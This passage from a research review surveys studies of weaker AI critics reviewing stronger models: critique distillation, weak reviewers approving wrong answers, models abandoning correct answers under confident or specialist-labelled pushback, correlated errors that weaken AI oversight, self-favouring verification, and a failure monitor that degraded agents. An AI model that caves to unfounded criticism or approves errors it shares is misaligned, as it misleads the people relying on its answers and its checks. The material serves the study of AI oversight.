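Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. Their method, on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), has the model learn from answers it has just written ("on-policy") by imitating the predictions it makes when it can see a critique ("distillation"). Each round has five steps:

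1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak model critiques every answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer with the help of its critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique also passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
5. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the question and the critique, then goes through the original answer and predicts each next token. The model in training sees only the question and the answer so far, and learns to make the same predictions.

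The updated model then writes new answers, with new mistakes for the critic to comment on. If x is the question, f the critique and y the original answer, the loss for one example is

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π*(· | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) ),

where π is the model in training, π* is the frozen copy and y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before token t. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart.

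Suppose the strong model wrote that a 20% discount on a £50 coat brings the price to £30, and the critique is "Recheck the subtraction." Given this critique, the frozen copy assigns "40" a much higher probability where the answer has "30". The model in training learns to favour "40" there without seeing the critique.

For the instruction-following test, Phi-4 trained on 2,500 examples. Its critic, Phi-4-mini, had already trained on a different 2,500. Phi-4's IFEval score, averaged over eight answers per task, rose from 61.60% to 68.74%. This gain was about two-thirds as large as the gain from a critique at inference time. The share of tasks with at least one correct answer among the eight rose from 75.97% to 80.41%.

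To test reasoning, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 129 GPQA questions, with Qwen3-1.7B as its critic, and tested it on 121 others. Its average score rose from 38.22% to 42.67%, and the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts rose from 70.25% to 76.86%.

These are the highest values reached during training, and the two measures peaked at different points. This hardly matters on IFEval, where the average was still 68.69% at the end. On GPQA, the average ended at 39.26%, only one point above where it started. With so few test questions, picking the best of ten checkpoints could produce much of the reported gain by chance.

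Besides a weak critic, OPCD needs reliable answers, because its filter must check whether each revised answer is correct. Yet the method is meant for situations in which reliable answers are scarce. Anyone who has them could reward the strong model for correct answers directly, without a critic. Jin and colleagues do not compare OPCD with that alternative, so the results don't show how much the weak model's critiques add beyond rewarding correct answers alone.

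*Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares training Qwen3-8B with and without revisions written by a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which is the version of Qwen3-8B from before its later training. Qwen3-8B-Base wrote the revisions using critiques that contained the correct answers. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.55% after learning from these revisions, about 1.8 points more than the 63.75% it reached through reinforcement learning without critiques.

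### When the weak model has to find the error

In Jin and colleagues' tests, the strong model revised every answer, regardless of the critic's verdict. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had the strong model revise only the answers that a reviewer rejected. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of them, then reviewed Gemini's solutions.

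Llama accepted 98 of the 100 solutions, including 46 of the 48 wrong ones. Gemini repeated its wrong answers on the two that Llama rejected. The review therefore changed no answers, but it raised the number of tokens per problem from 668 to 1,353. In one case, Llama praised a solution for correctly calculating an area and reaching the final answer of 6, when the right answer was 133.

Llama was given only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and it had mostly returned empty text when the prompt was longer, so it might do better in another set-up. But the result also raises a doubt about Jin and colleagues' gains. A strong model that revises only when a weak critic finds an error may never revise, but if it revises every time, the critic can look useful when the improvement comes from the second pass.

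Letting the weaker model write the final answer is even riskier. Zhang and Shrestha had the weaker model in each of their 48 pairs revise the stronger one's answers. The revisions were significantly worse than the originals in 22 pairs and better in only 8, with an average loss of 1.6 points. In the worst case they highlight, Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on code by 12 points.

The weaker model's critique did harm in 10 of the 13 pairs whose accuracy differed by at least 14 points, but in only 12 of the 35 closer pairs. Among the closer pairs, the weaker models that helped were less likely than those that did harm to turn the stronger model's right answers into wrong ones. On questions that only the stronger model had solved, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time in the pairs that improved and 72% of the time in the pairs that got worse. The weaker models that helped were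 no better at getting their own right answers into the final version.

The same thing can happen with much stronger models. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 lowered the pass rate of Claude's programs. These results support Jin and colleagues' arrangement, in which the stronger model keeps control of the final answer.

A weak critic can also fail during training. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to write reasoning traces (the step-by-step working that leads to an answer) in the style of Alibaba's Qwen models. A critic learned to tell these imitations from real Qwen traces, and its verdicts were meant to help the generator improve. The first critic was smaller than the generator and learned shortcuts within a few hundred training steps. It still scored well on pairs it had not seen, but its verdicts gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang then switched to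 a critic at least as large as the generator.

Wang gives no figures for the failed attempt, and the critic was judging whether a trace was authentic, not whether it was correct. The attempt is still a useful warning that a critic can pass its own test and give worthless feedback. A critic can also help a generator much larger than itself. *DeepCritic* (2025) used a trained 7-billion-parameter critic to correct a 72-billion-parameter generator.

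### Strong models that accept wrong criticism

Keeping the strong model in control protects its right answers only if it can resist bad advice. In one of Tanveer's examples, Gemini correctly answered 17 to a problem about counting circles. A reviewer, in this case another copy of Gemini, cited a theorem about triangles and wrongly argued that the number must be smaller. Gemini changed its answer to 7.

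As the net-gain formula implies, such mistakes matter more when the generator is more accurate. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, restate the formula's threshold as a ratio for yes-or-no questions. In terms of the recovery rate r, the disruption rate d and the initial accuracy a, revision raises accuracy only if

r/d > a/(1 − a).

At 90% accuracy, the model has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and at 95% accuracy, more than 19 times as likely.

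Tang and Lin tested whether models are this selective. Five models answered 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence. A second assistant then gave the opposite answer with no reasons. When the prompt described this assistant as a specialist, the accuracy of all five models fell, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its right answers when the supposed specialist disagreed, and 10.0% when the assistant had no such label.

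A smaller test with 250 questions included four newer models. Of all nine models, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy. The other commercial models changed wrong answers only 1.1 to 2.9 times as often as right ones, but they needed to do so roughly 5 to 9 times as often to break even.

Giving reasons, as a real critic would, seems to make the problem worse. In another of Tang and Lin's tests, the supposed specialist offered a short argument written by GPT-4o-mini. This made five models change their answers more often, by 12.7 to 35.6 points, and Llama-3.3-70B lost 28.4 points of accuracy. The prompts also differed in how much filler text they contained, so the increase is only a rough measure of what the argument added. But it suggests that a fairly weak model can mislead a stronger one by arguing for the wrong answer.

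Recent models vary widely in how well they resist false challenges. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, asked ten commercial models about computer-generated images and then challenged their answers with false assertions. The models, which included Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, abandoned right answers 6 to 73 percentage points more often than when unchallenged. They differed much less in accuracy, so a model's test score is a poor guide to whether it will keep a right answer when challenged.

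However, a model that rarely gives up right answers may also rarely correct wrong ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up the fewest right answers but also corrected the fewest wrong ones. Grok 4.6 gave up only slightly more right answers and corrected substantially more wrong ones.

When the models saw real answers from other models, all ten corrected more of their errors, by 9 to 35 points. Five showed no measurable increase in how often they abandoned right answers, and only one showed an increase of more than ten points. Three invented peers who all gave the same answer did more damage than the real ones in every case. Tests that use only false feedback therefore probably overstate the harm an ordinary critic would do, since such a critic is often right.

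A model is especially likely to abandon a right answer when several other models agree on a wrong one. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers were divided, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. They abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers were wrong, but corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six were right. The questions that a model gets wrong are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

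Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers when a group unanimously supported a wrong one, compared with 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B. But Gemma also accepted only 5.0% of the corrections when the group was unanimously right.

Weaker partners can mislead a stronger model even when nobody sets them up to be wrong. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen3-4B judged answers with 87.81% accuracy on its own. When it debated each case with two weaker models, the group's best configuration was 84.52% accurate.

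The wording of the criticism may matter. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* asked GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" about 20 questions it had answered correctly, and the model changed four of its answers (20%) to wrong ones. Critiquing the model's reasoning without saying the answer was wrong caused no such changes in GPT-5.2 or GPT-4 Turbo. The sample is small, with only 20 correct answers per model, but the result fits Jin and colleagues' advice that a weak critic should suggest what to check and leave the verdict to the stronger model.

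### Learning from weaker models' mistakes

A weak model can also help without criticising anything. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak model's mistakes to warn a larger model about errors it is likely to make. This depends on models from the same family making similar kinds of mistakes, such as misreading the problem, skipping a step or counting something twice.

Researchers ranked types of error by how often the models made them. The combined ranking for three small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for the 72-billion-parameter version. The correlation between small Llama models and the large Qwen model was only 0.46.

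The method, CritICL, first builds a bank of mistakes:

1. The small models answer about 15,000 mathematics questions, five times each.
2. Wu and colleagues keep the wrong answers.
3. GPT-4o-mini labels the types of error in each wrong answer and writes a critique of it.

When the large model gets a new question, its prompt includes up to five of these examples. One version of the method chooses examples of the most common errors in the model's family. The other asks the large model to predict which errors the question is likely to cause, then looks up examples of those errors.

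With the first version, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 59.2% on five mathematics tests, compared with 56.3% when the prompt contained five ordinary worked examples. A vote among five answers scored 59.0%, which is too close to show that CritICL is more accurate than voting. CritICL used only a single answer, though, and took 3,928 tokens per question on MATH, compared with 5,059 for the vote. A vote among seven answers scored 57.0%, two points below the vote among five, which suggests that the averages are noisy.

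The small models don't write the critiques, so the gain might come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge or from a more informative prompt. Wu and colleagues tested these explanations by changing the prompt's contents. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's average on four of the tests.

| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five ordinary worked examples | 56.8% |
| Small models' wrong answers, without critiques | 57.3% |
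| Correct solutions, retrieved for the question | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini's critiques, not matched to error types | 57.7% |
| Critiques with shuffled error labels | 57.8% |
| CritICL | 59.9% |

Unmatched or mismatched critiques produce about a third of the gain, and matching critiques to the family's typical errors produces the rest. The small models show which errors to warn about, but the bank still needs correct answers to identify the mistakes and another capable model to explain them.

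It also matters which models made the mistakes. In another test on three sets of mathematics problems, a bank of small Qwen models' mistakes raised Qwen2.5-72B's average by 2.8 points over ordinary worked examples, compared with 1.5 points for a bank of small Llama models' mistakes.

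## Another model's critique compared with self-critique

The small Qwen models' errors were useful warnings for a larger Qwen model because models in the same family tend to make similar mistakes. This similarity is a drawback in a critic, which is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. That would be a reason to use a critic from another family, even if it is no more capable than the generator.

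Any benefit of getting a critique from a different model is hard to isolate because the two models usually differ in ability too. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's programs by 5.2 percentage points more than GPT-5.5's own review did. But Claude was also better at programming, so its greater ability may explain the extra gain.

### RealCritic: self-critique and cross-critique

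*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a critique by whether it leads to a right answer. Six models each read a question and an answer, checked the answer step by step until they found an error, and then wrote a corrected solution. They reviewed their own answers in self-critique and answers from a pool of open models in cross-critique. The 2,093 questions came from five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science.

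| Model | Answering alone | After self-critique | After cross-critique (starting from about 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique lowered the accuracy of every model except o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, while cross-critique raised accuracy in all six cases. Most models changed fewer than 5% of answers from wrong to right in self-critique, compared with 30–45% in cross-critique on the easier tasks, ARC (school science) and GSM8K. But cross-critique also changed more answers from right to wrong, including 15–30% of all answers on the harder science questions in GPQA and MMLU-STEM.

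These percentages are shares of all answers, and the two settings started with very different shares of correct answers. GPT-4o had already solved 94.9% of the GSM8K problems, so self-critique could have fixed at most 5.1%. In cross-critique, half the answers were wrong by design, so fixing 30–45% of all answers means fixing 60–90% of the wrong ones. Likewise, disruption of 15–30% of all answers means spoiling roughly 30–60% of the right ones. GPT-4o's self-critique must have spoiled at least 29% of its right answers on both GPQA and MMLU-STEM, so the two settings differ much less than in the raw figures.

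Tang and colleagues also deliberately chose answers that were difficult to judge for cross-critique. When several models got a question wrong, the researchers used the strongest model's answer. When several got it right, they preferred the weakest model's answer, which often had flawed steps. They did not select the self-critique answers this way.

The other problem is that the critic also wrote the correction, so it may have solved the question again instead of relying on its critique. The researchers had another model check for critics that skipped the critique, and human reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled critiques followed the required format. But a critic can follow the format and still work out the answer from scratch, especially when its instructions tell it to recalculate every step. In a further test with only wrong answers, Llama fixed 85.3% on GSM8K and 18.7% on OlympiadBench,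 a set of competition problems. It could solve 93.4% of GSM8K and 31.1% of OlympiadBench unaided, so it mostly corrected the kinds of problem it could already solve.

In a rough comparison of the table's first and last columns, seeing another model's answer was no better than starting afresh for most of the models. Three of the six scored 3.5 to 8.9 points lower after cross-critique than when they answered alone, and Llama scored about the same. Mistral Large gained 2.1 points and o1-mini gained 6.3. But o1-mini's unaided scores were oddly low on some easy tasks (68.1% on ARC, where the others scored 87–94%), so its first answers may have failed for reasons unrelated to reasoning, such as formatting.

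Results from an earlier benchmark, *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), suggest that independence may matter. In it, 17 models judged about 3,800 answers written by eight models. Stronger models were better critics overall, and weak models' answers were easier to judge. Yet some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as that model judged its own, or better. Greater ability can't explain this, since the outside critic was worse at solving the problems.

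Lin and colleagues scored only the critic's verdict, and a critic can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. When Tang and colleagues had graduate students read 100 critiques of this kind, about 81 had the right verdict, but 26 of those were poor. The models in the 2024 benchmark, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are also long out of date.

### How shared errors hide mistakes

Suppose a generator answers 100 four-option questions and gets 70 right. Each of two critics would also get 70 right. To check an answer, a critic solves the question itself and approves the generator's answer if the two match. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that real models often check answers this way.

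The first critic's errors are independent of the generator's. It solves 21 (70%) of the 30 questions the generator got wrong. On the other 9, it picks the generator's wrong option a third of the time, so it approves only 3 wrong answers. The second critic's errors overlap with the generator's. It fails on 24 of the same 30 questions and picks the generator's wrong option on 18 of them.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
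|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 70) | 49 | 64 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 30) | 3 | 18 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 76 | 76 |
| Approved answers that are right | 94% | 78% |

The two critics match each other in accuracy, both as solvers and as judges, but the independent critic's approval is much stronger evidence that an answer is right. If the generator kept trying until the critic approved, and these rates held, about 94% of the accepted answers would be right with the independent critic and 78% with the other.

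The first critic, which is more independent, also rejects more right answers (21, compared with 6 for the second), so a reviser that obeys every rejection has more chances to make a right answer wrong. If the critic replaces each rejected answer with its own, both pairs finish at 70%, because the final answer is then always the critic's. An independent critic improves the result only if the next step can use the disagreement, for instance by trying again or by checking which answer is right.

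### How similar models' errors are

Two accurate models agree often just because they are both usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For each of the two invented critics, the expected agreement with the generator is 0.7 × 0.7 (both right) plus 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ (both wrong with the same answer), or 52%. The independent critic agrees with the generator on 52 of the 100 questions, so its similarity is 0. The overlapping critic agrees on 82, so its similarity is (0.82 − 0.52)/0.48, or about 0.63. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

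Different models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two public leaderboards with hundreds of models. On one, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain mistakes.

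Switching to another company's model gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, sharing a developer added only 2 to 7 percentage points to the rate of identical errors, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them. Measuring how often two models make the same errors on real tasks is safer than relying on the developers' names.

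Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different developers. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models on two sets of questions. If the pattern holds for current models, a critic from another company will become less independent as models improve. It may still become more useful, because a better critic also answers more questions correctly.

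Similarity between models may also affect how they judge each other's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 others, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The researchers note that this doesn't prove similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody can yet make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

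### Critics from the same family and from other families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, made the broadest comparison, with 37 open models and nine kinds of task. Each critic returned a verdict on its own answers, on answers by other members of its family, and on answers by other families. Their measure of usefulness is

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − generator's accuracy.

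The independent critic in the example has a gain of 94 − 70 = 24 points, and the overlapping one has a gain of 8. To test whether this measure predicts real improvements, the researchers gave generators up to ten attempts, stopping when a critic accepted an answer. Across 144 pairs, the actual gains closely followed the predicted ones.

Gains were largest when the critic came from another model family and smallest when a model judged its own work. Across families, critics whose solutions resembled the generator's accepted more wrong answers and produced smaller gains. Training Qwen models to reason made them better judges of other families' work but less useful as judges of their own.

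Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from self-critique because they already check themselves while answering. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models' outputs, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this explanation is right, self-critique mostly repeats checks the model has already made, while a different model's critique adds a new one.

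Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

But this comparison doesn't control for the generator's ability. A strong model critiquing itself judges only a strong model's answers, while its results with other families are averaged over many generators, including weak ones. Critique can raise accuracy by at most 5 points if the generator is already right 95% of the time, but by up to 50 if it is right half the time. Weak generators' errors are also easier to find, so strong critics would appear to do better with other families even if similarity made no difference.

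Zhou and colleagues measured how much the generator's strength affects whether a critic catches its errors, using 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and critics. On mathematics problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same company, which may account for some of the drop, but nearly all the critics showed the same pattern.

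As generators got stronger, critics still recognised correct answers but missed more of the wrong ones. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. When a strong model makes an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, the rest of its reasoning tends to follow consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound.

Filtering answers with another model can help a cheaper generator nearly match a more expensive one. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. With strong generators, GPT-4o was hardly a better filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither filter caught many errors.

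On a difficult problem, the critic may also reject a right answer after getting the problem wrong itself. On the harder problems, 39% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

### Whose wrong answers a model accepts

A fairer test gives every critic the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a new session, without being told which model had written them. The statistical analysis adjusted for differences in how readily each critic approves answers and how convincing each model's errors are.

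All six critics were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. For example, a critic that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

A model can miss its own errors without recognising or favouring its own work. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, it made the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time. Another model's advantage as a critic probably comes partly from being able to answer some of the questions the generator got wrong. The experiment can't separate this from differences in how the models judge an answer, but someone choosing a critic would benefit either way.

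In a self-correction loop, these false approvals prevented most repairs. After five rounds, the models had corrected only 1.5–5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the question set. In most of the other cases, the answer was still wrong and the model still approved it.

A model can also catch some of its own false approvals without a second model. The researchers had the same model identify a specific visual difference between its answer and a rival one, then examine the image for that detail with both answers hidden. An early version of this check caught 24% of the false approvals but also overturned 12% of the correct ones. A more developed version, MirageCheck, did better than the best method that only had the model answer again without seeing its first answer. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* similarly found that explicit criteria made models' judgments more accurate. Without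 them, models were often worse at checking answers than at solving the same problems, and especially poor at rejecting wrong ones.

The models in the medical study were small, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the task depended on reading images, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models or for text.

### A different model or a new session

Some of the apparent benefit of using another model may come from how the answer is presented. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites Tsui's (2025) test of 14 open models, which missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when these appeared to come from someone else. In such cases the model can already find the error, and starting a new session or changing the label on the answer might be enough to get it to do so.

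The evidence for new sessions is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested them on 30 documents and programs with planted errors, which were later used to compare different developers' models. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of comments that were correct. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But the first review in the original session scored 27.1%, so the new session's advantage over it could easily be chance. The results therefore favor a new session when the same model is used for a second review.

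Song's later experiment adds other models to this comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work, and GPT-5.4 was the strongest outside reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review did not score significantly better than a single Claude review in a new session. One review from each model found 56.7% of the planted errors combined, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so its advantage over two Claude reviews may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using different models.

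The two models' findings also differed partly by chance. Findings from two sessions of the same model overlapped by only 52%, not much more than the 41% overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4. Running the first model again would therefore produce much of the variety that a second model appears to add.

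## An accurate failure detector that made agents worse

Even when a critic predicts failure accurately, someone has to decide how to use its predictions. Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic on agents that take several steps, such as searching for information, before answering. The critic was very good at predicting which runs would fail, but in most of their tests, letting it intervene made the agents fail more often.

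### A small critic and two interventions

The critic was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to estimate the risk of failure while an agent was still working. It monitored three larger models: Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1.

The failure detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) define AUROC as the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the predictor gives the failed run the higher risk. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

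If the critic's estimate passed a threshold, normally 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or left it in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The standard warning contained a request to reconsider, but no specific error or suggested fix.

The agents attempted three sets of tasks, three times each. HotPotQA (100 questions) requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, GAIA (30 tasks) tests general assistants, and ALFWorld (202 tasks) simulates household chores in text. The table gives success rates. Where there are two figures, the second is for a calibrated critic, whose probabilities the researchers rescaled to match how often the agents failed. Rescaling changes how often the critic intervenes but not how it ranks the runs.

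| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Undo the last action | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% / 38.0% | 34.7% / 36.7% |
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% / 54.7% | 51.3% / 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% / 68.7% | 67.3% / 66.7% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% / 16.7% | 12.2% / 14.4% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% / 12.2% | 8.9% / 10.0% |
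| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% / 27.8% | 23.3% / 31.1% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% / 6.9% | 8.6% / 7.8% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% / 15.0% | – |

On HotPotQA, undoing actions lowered MiniMax's score by 26 percentage points and at best left GLM's unchanged. MiniMax's score fell even more on GAIA. The GAIA test had only 30 tasks, too few to reliably detect differences that weren't at least about 12 points, so the smaller losses there may be noise.

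The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. Qwen's best result was a gain of 2.8 points, from 35 successes in 606 runs to 52. The paper gives a p-value of 0.014. If that is uncorrected, adjusting for the four versions of the critic in the table would raise it to about 0.056. All the ALFWorld results were gains, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence that the critic harmed MiniMax.

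### How the critic broke successful runs

In every HotPotQA run that failed because of the critic, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. For example, one question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man". Without the critic, Qwen correctly answered "Gweilo" straight away. With the critic, it became less certain of its answer after three interventions and gave it in Chinese characters instead of English.

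One intervention could also lead to another. Qwen immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* appeared in *Scream 2*, but the critic objected and Qwen started searching. The search triggered another objection, and Qwen used up its 18 steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer to 3.3% of HotPotQA questions on its own and to 46.1% with the critic. Some of MiniMax's collapse may therefore depend on the step limit, and a system that required an answer before the last step might have lost less.

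The same pressure sometimes helped. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen first guessed Carter. After three interventions, it researched the question and correctly answered Seals. The critic's objections seem to have pushed Qwen to look further, which helps when the first guess is wrong but can do harm otherwise.

In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen on its own failed only 42 of the 100. It therefore intervened repeatedly on at least 36 questions that Qwen would have got right. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because it measures only how well the critic ranks failed runs above successful ones. If a critic gave every successful run a risk of 70% and every failed run a risk of 90%, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold of 60% would flag every run.

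Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tried six values between 0.4 and 0.9 with Qwen on HotPotQA, and the best reached 54%, below the 57% Qwen scored alone. Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. That small difference could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the critic's timing was better than random.

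The researchers attribute GLM's resilience partly to calibration, which cut the critic's interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task for GLM but hardly changed the number for MiniMax. But GLM also kept its full 70.3% on HotPotQA when the uncalibrated critic was undoing its actions, so fewer interventions can't be the main explanation. The agents must also have differed in how they reacted to interruptions.

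More detailed feedback had mixed effects. Replacing the standard warning with a short explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen's score on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, but lowered MiniMax's score from 36.7% to 24.7%. The experiment did not test explanations from a second model that could diagnose the error.

### How much a perfect predictor could gain

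A larger critic predicted failure no better. Vasudev and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version in four ways, and the best had an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.936 for the smaller critic. They suspect the main limit was the variety of the training data.

They also estimated how much a perfect predictor, or oracle, would help by intervening only in runs that were going to fail. On HotPotQA, with the calibrated critic undoing actions, it would have raised success by 4.0 points for MiniMax, 4.7 for GLM and 7.7 for Qwen, which the paper gives as a ceiling of 4 to 8 points. The paper's conclusion cites the oracle analysis for a limit of 1 to 3 points in favourable conditions, but that range matches the gains measured on ALFWorld.

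The oracle scores also show how many runs the real critic rescued and how many it broke. An oracle breaks nothing, so its gain is the number of rescued runs, and its score minus the real critic's is the number of broken runs. The table gives these figures per 100 runs, with the recovery rate r, the disruption rate d and the threshold d/(r + d).

| Agent | Rescued | Broken | r | d | Threshold | Failure rate without critic |
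|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 11% | 47% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 | 10.0 | 18% | 18% | 49% | 43% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 16% | 9% | 36% | 30% |

These rates differ from those in the paper's appendix, which combines HotPotQA and GAIA. The appendix lists 58 rescued and 13 broken runs for GLM. That would imply a large improvement, but GLM never improved on either benchmark. The figures derived from the oracle scores at least fit the reported results.

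The ceiling is low because undoing an action rarely rescued a failing run, even when the critic was right to intervene. It therefore applies to this intervention, not to critics in general. Vasudev and colleagues deliberately chose simple interventions, and a critic that explained what had gone wrong might rescue more runs.

Choosing the better of two finished runs could improve results more, by 6.7 to 11 points on HotPotQA if the choice is always right. It also avoids interrupting an agent that is about to succeed.

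### Hard tasks and bad runs

A predictor can reach a high AUROC just by identifying hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. But its AUROC within each task is 0.5, no better than chance, because it gives every run of that task the same risk.

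The same pattern appeared in large collections of agent runs. In one, a predictor based only on how often each agent failed each task scored 0.945 overall. Predictors that read the run itself scored only 0.52 within tasks after two turns and 0.54 after five. In a simulation with a fixed budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when the score within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite the critic in Vasudev and colleagues' study as one that was scored across tasks, but they did not retest it. Vasudev and colleagues ran a small test on tasks where an agent had succeeded in one run and failed in another, checking whether the critic gave the successful run the lower risk. It did so for 7 of 11 tasks with GLM and 2 of 8 with Qwen, or 9 of 19 in all. That is too few tasks to be conclusive, but the result is about what guessing would produce, even though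 the critic's overall AUROC for Qwen was 0.98.

According to Shi and Assunção, a coding agent may fail because the problem is too hard for most models, because the agent is weak, or because one attempt went badly. Retrying with the same agent makes sense only in the last case. A critic that mainly detects hard tasks will prompt retries where they are least likely to work.

### What happens after the alarm

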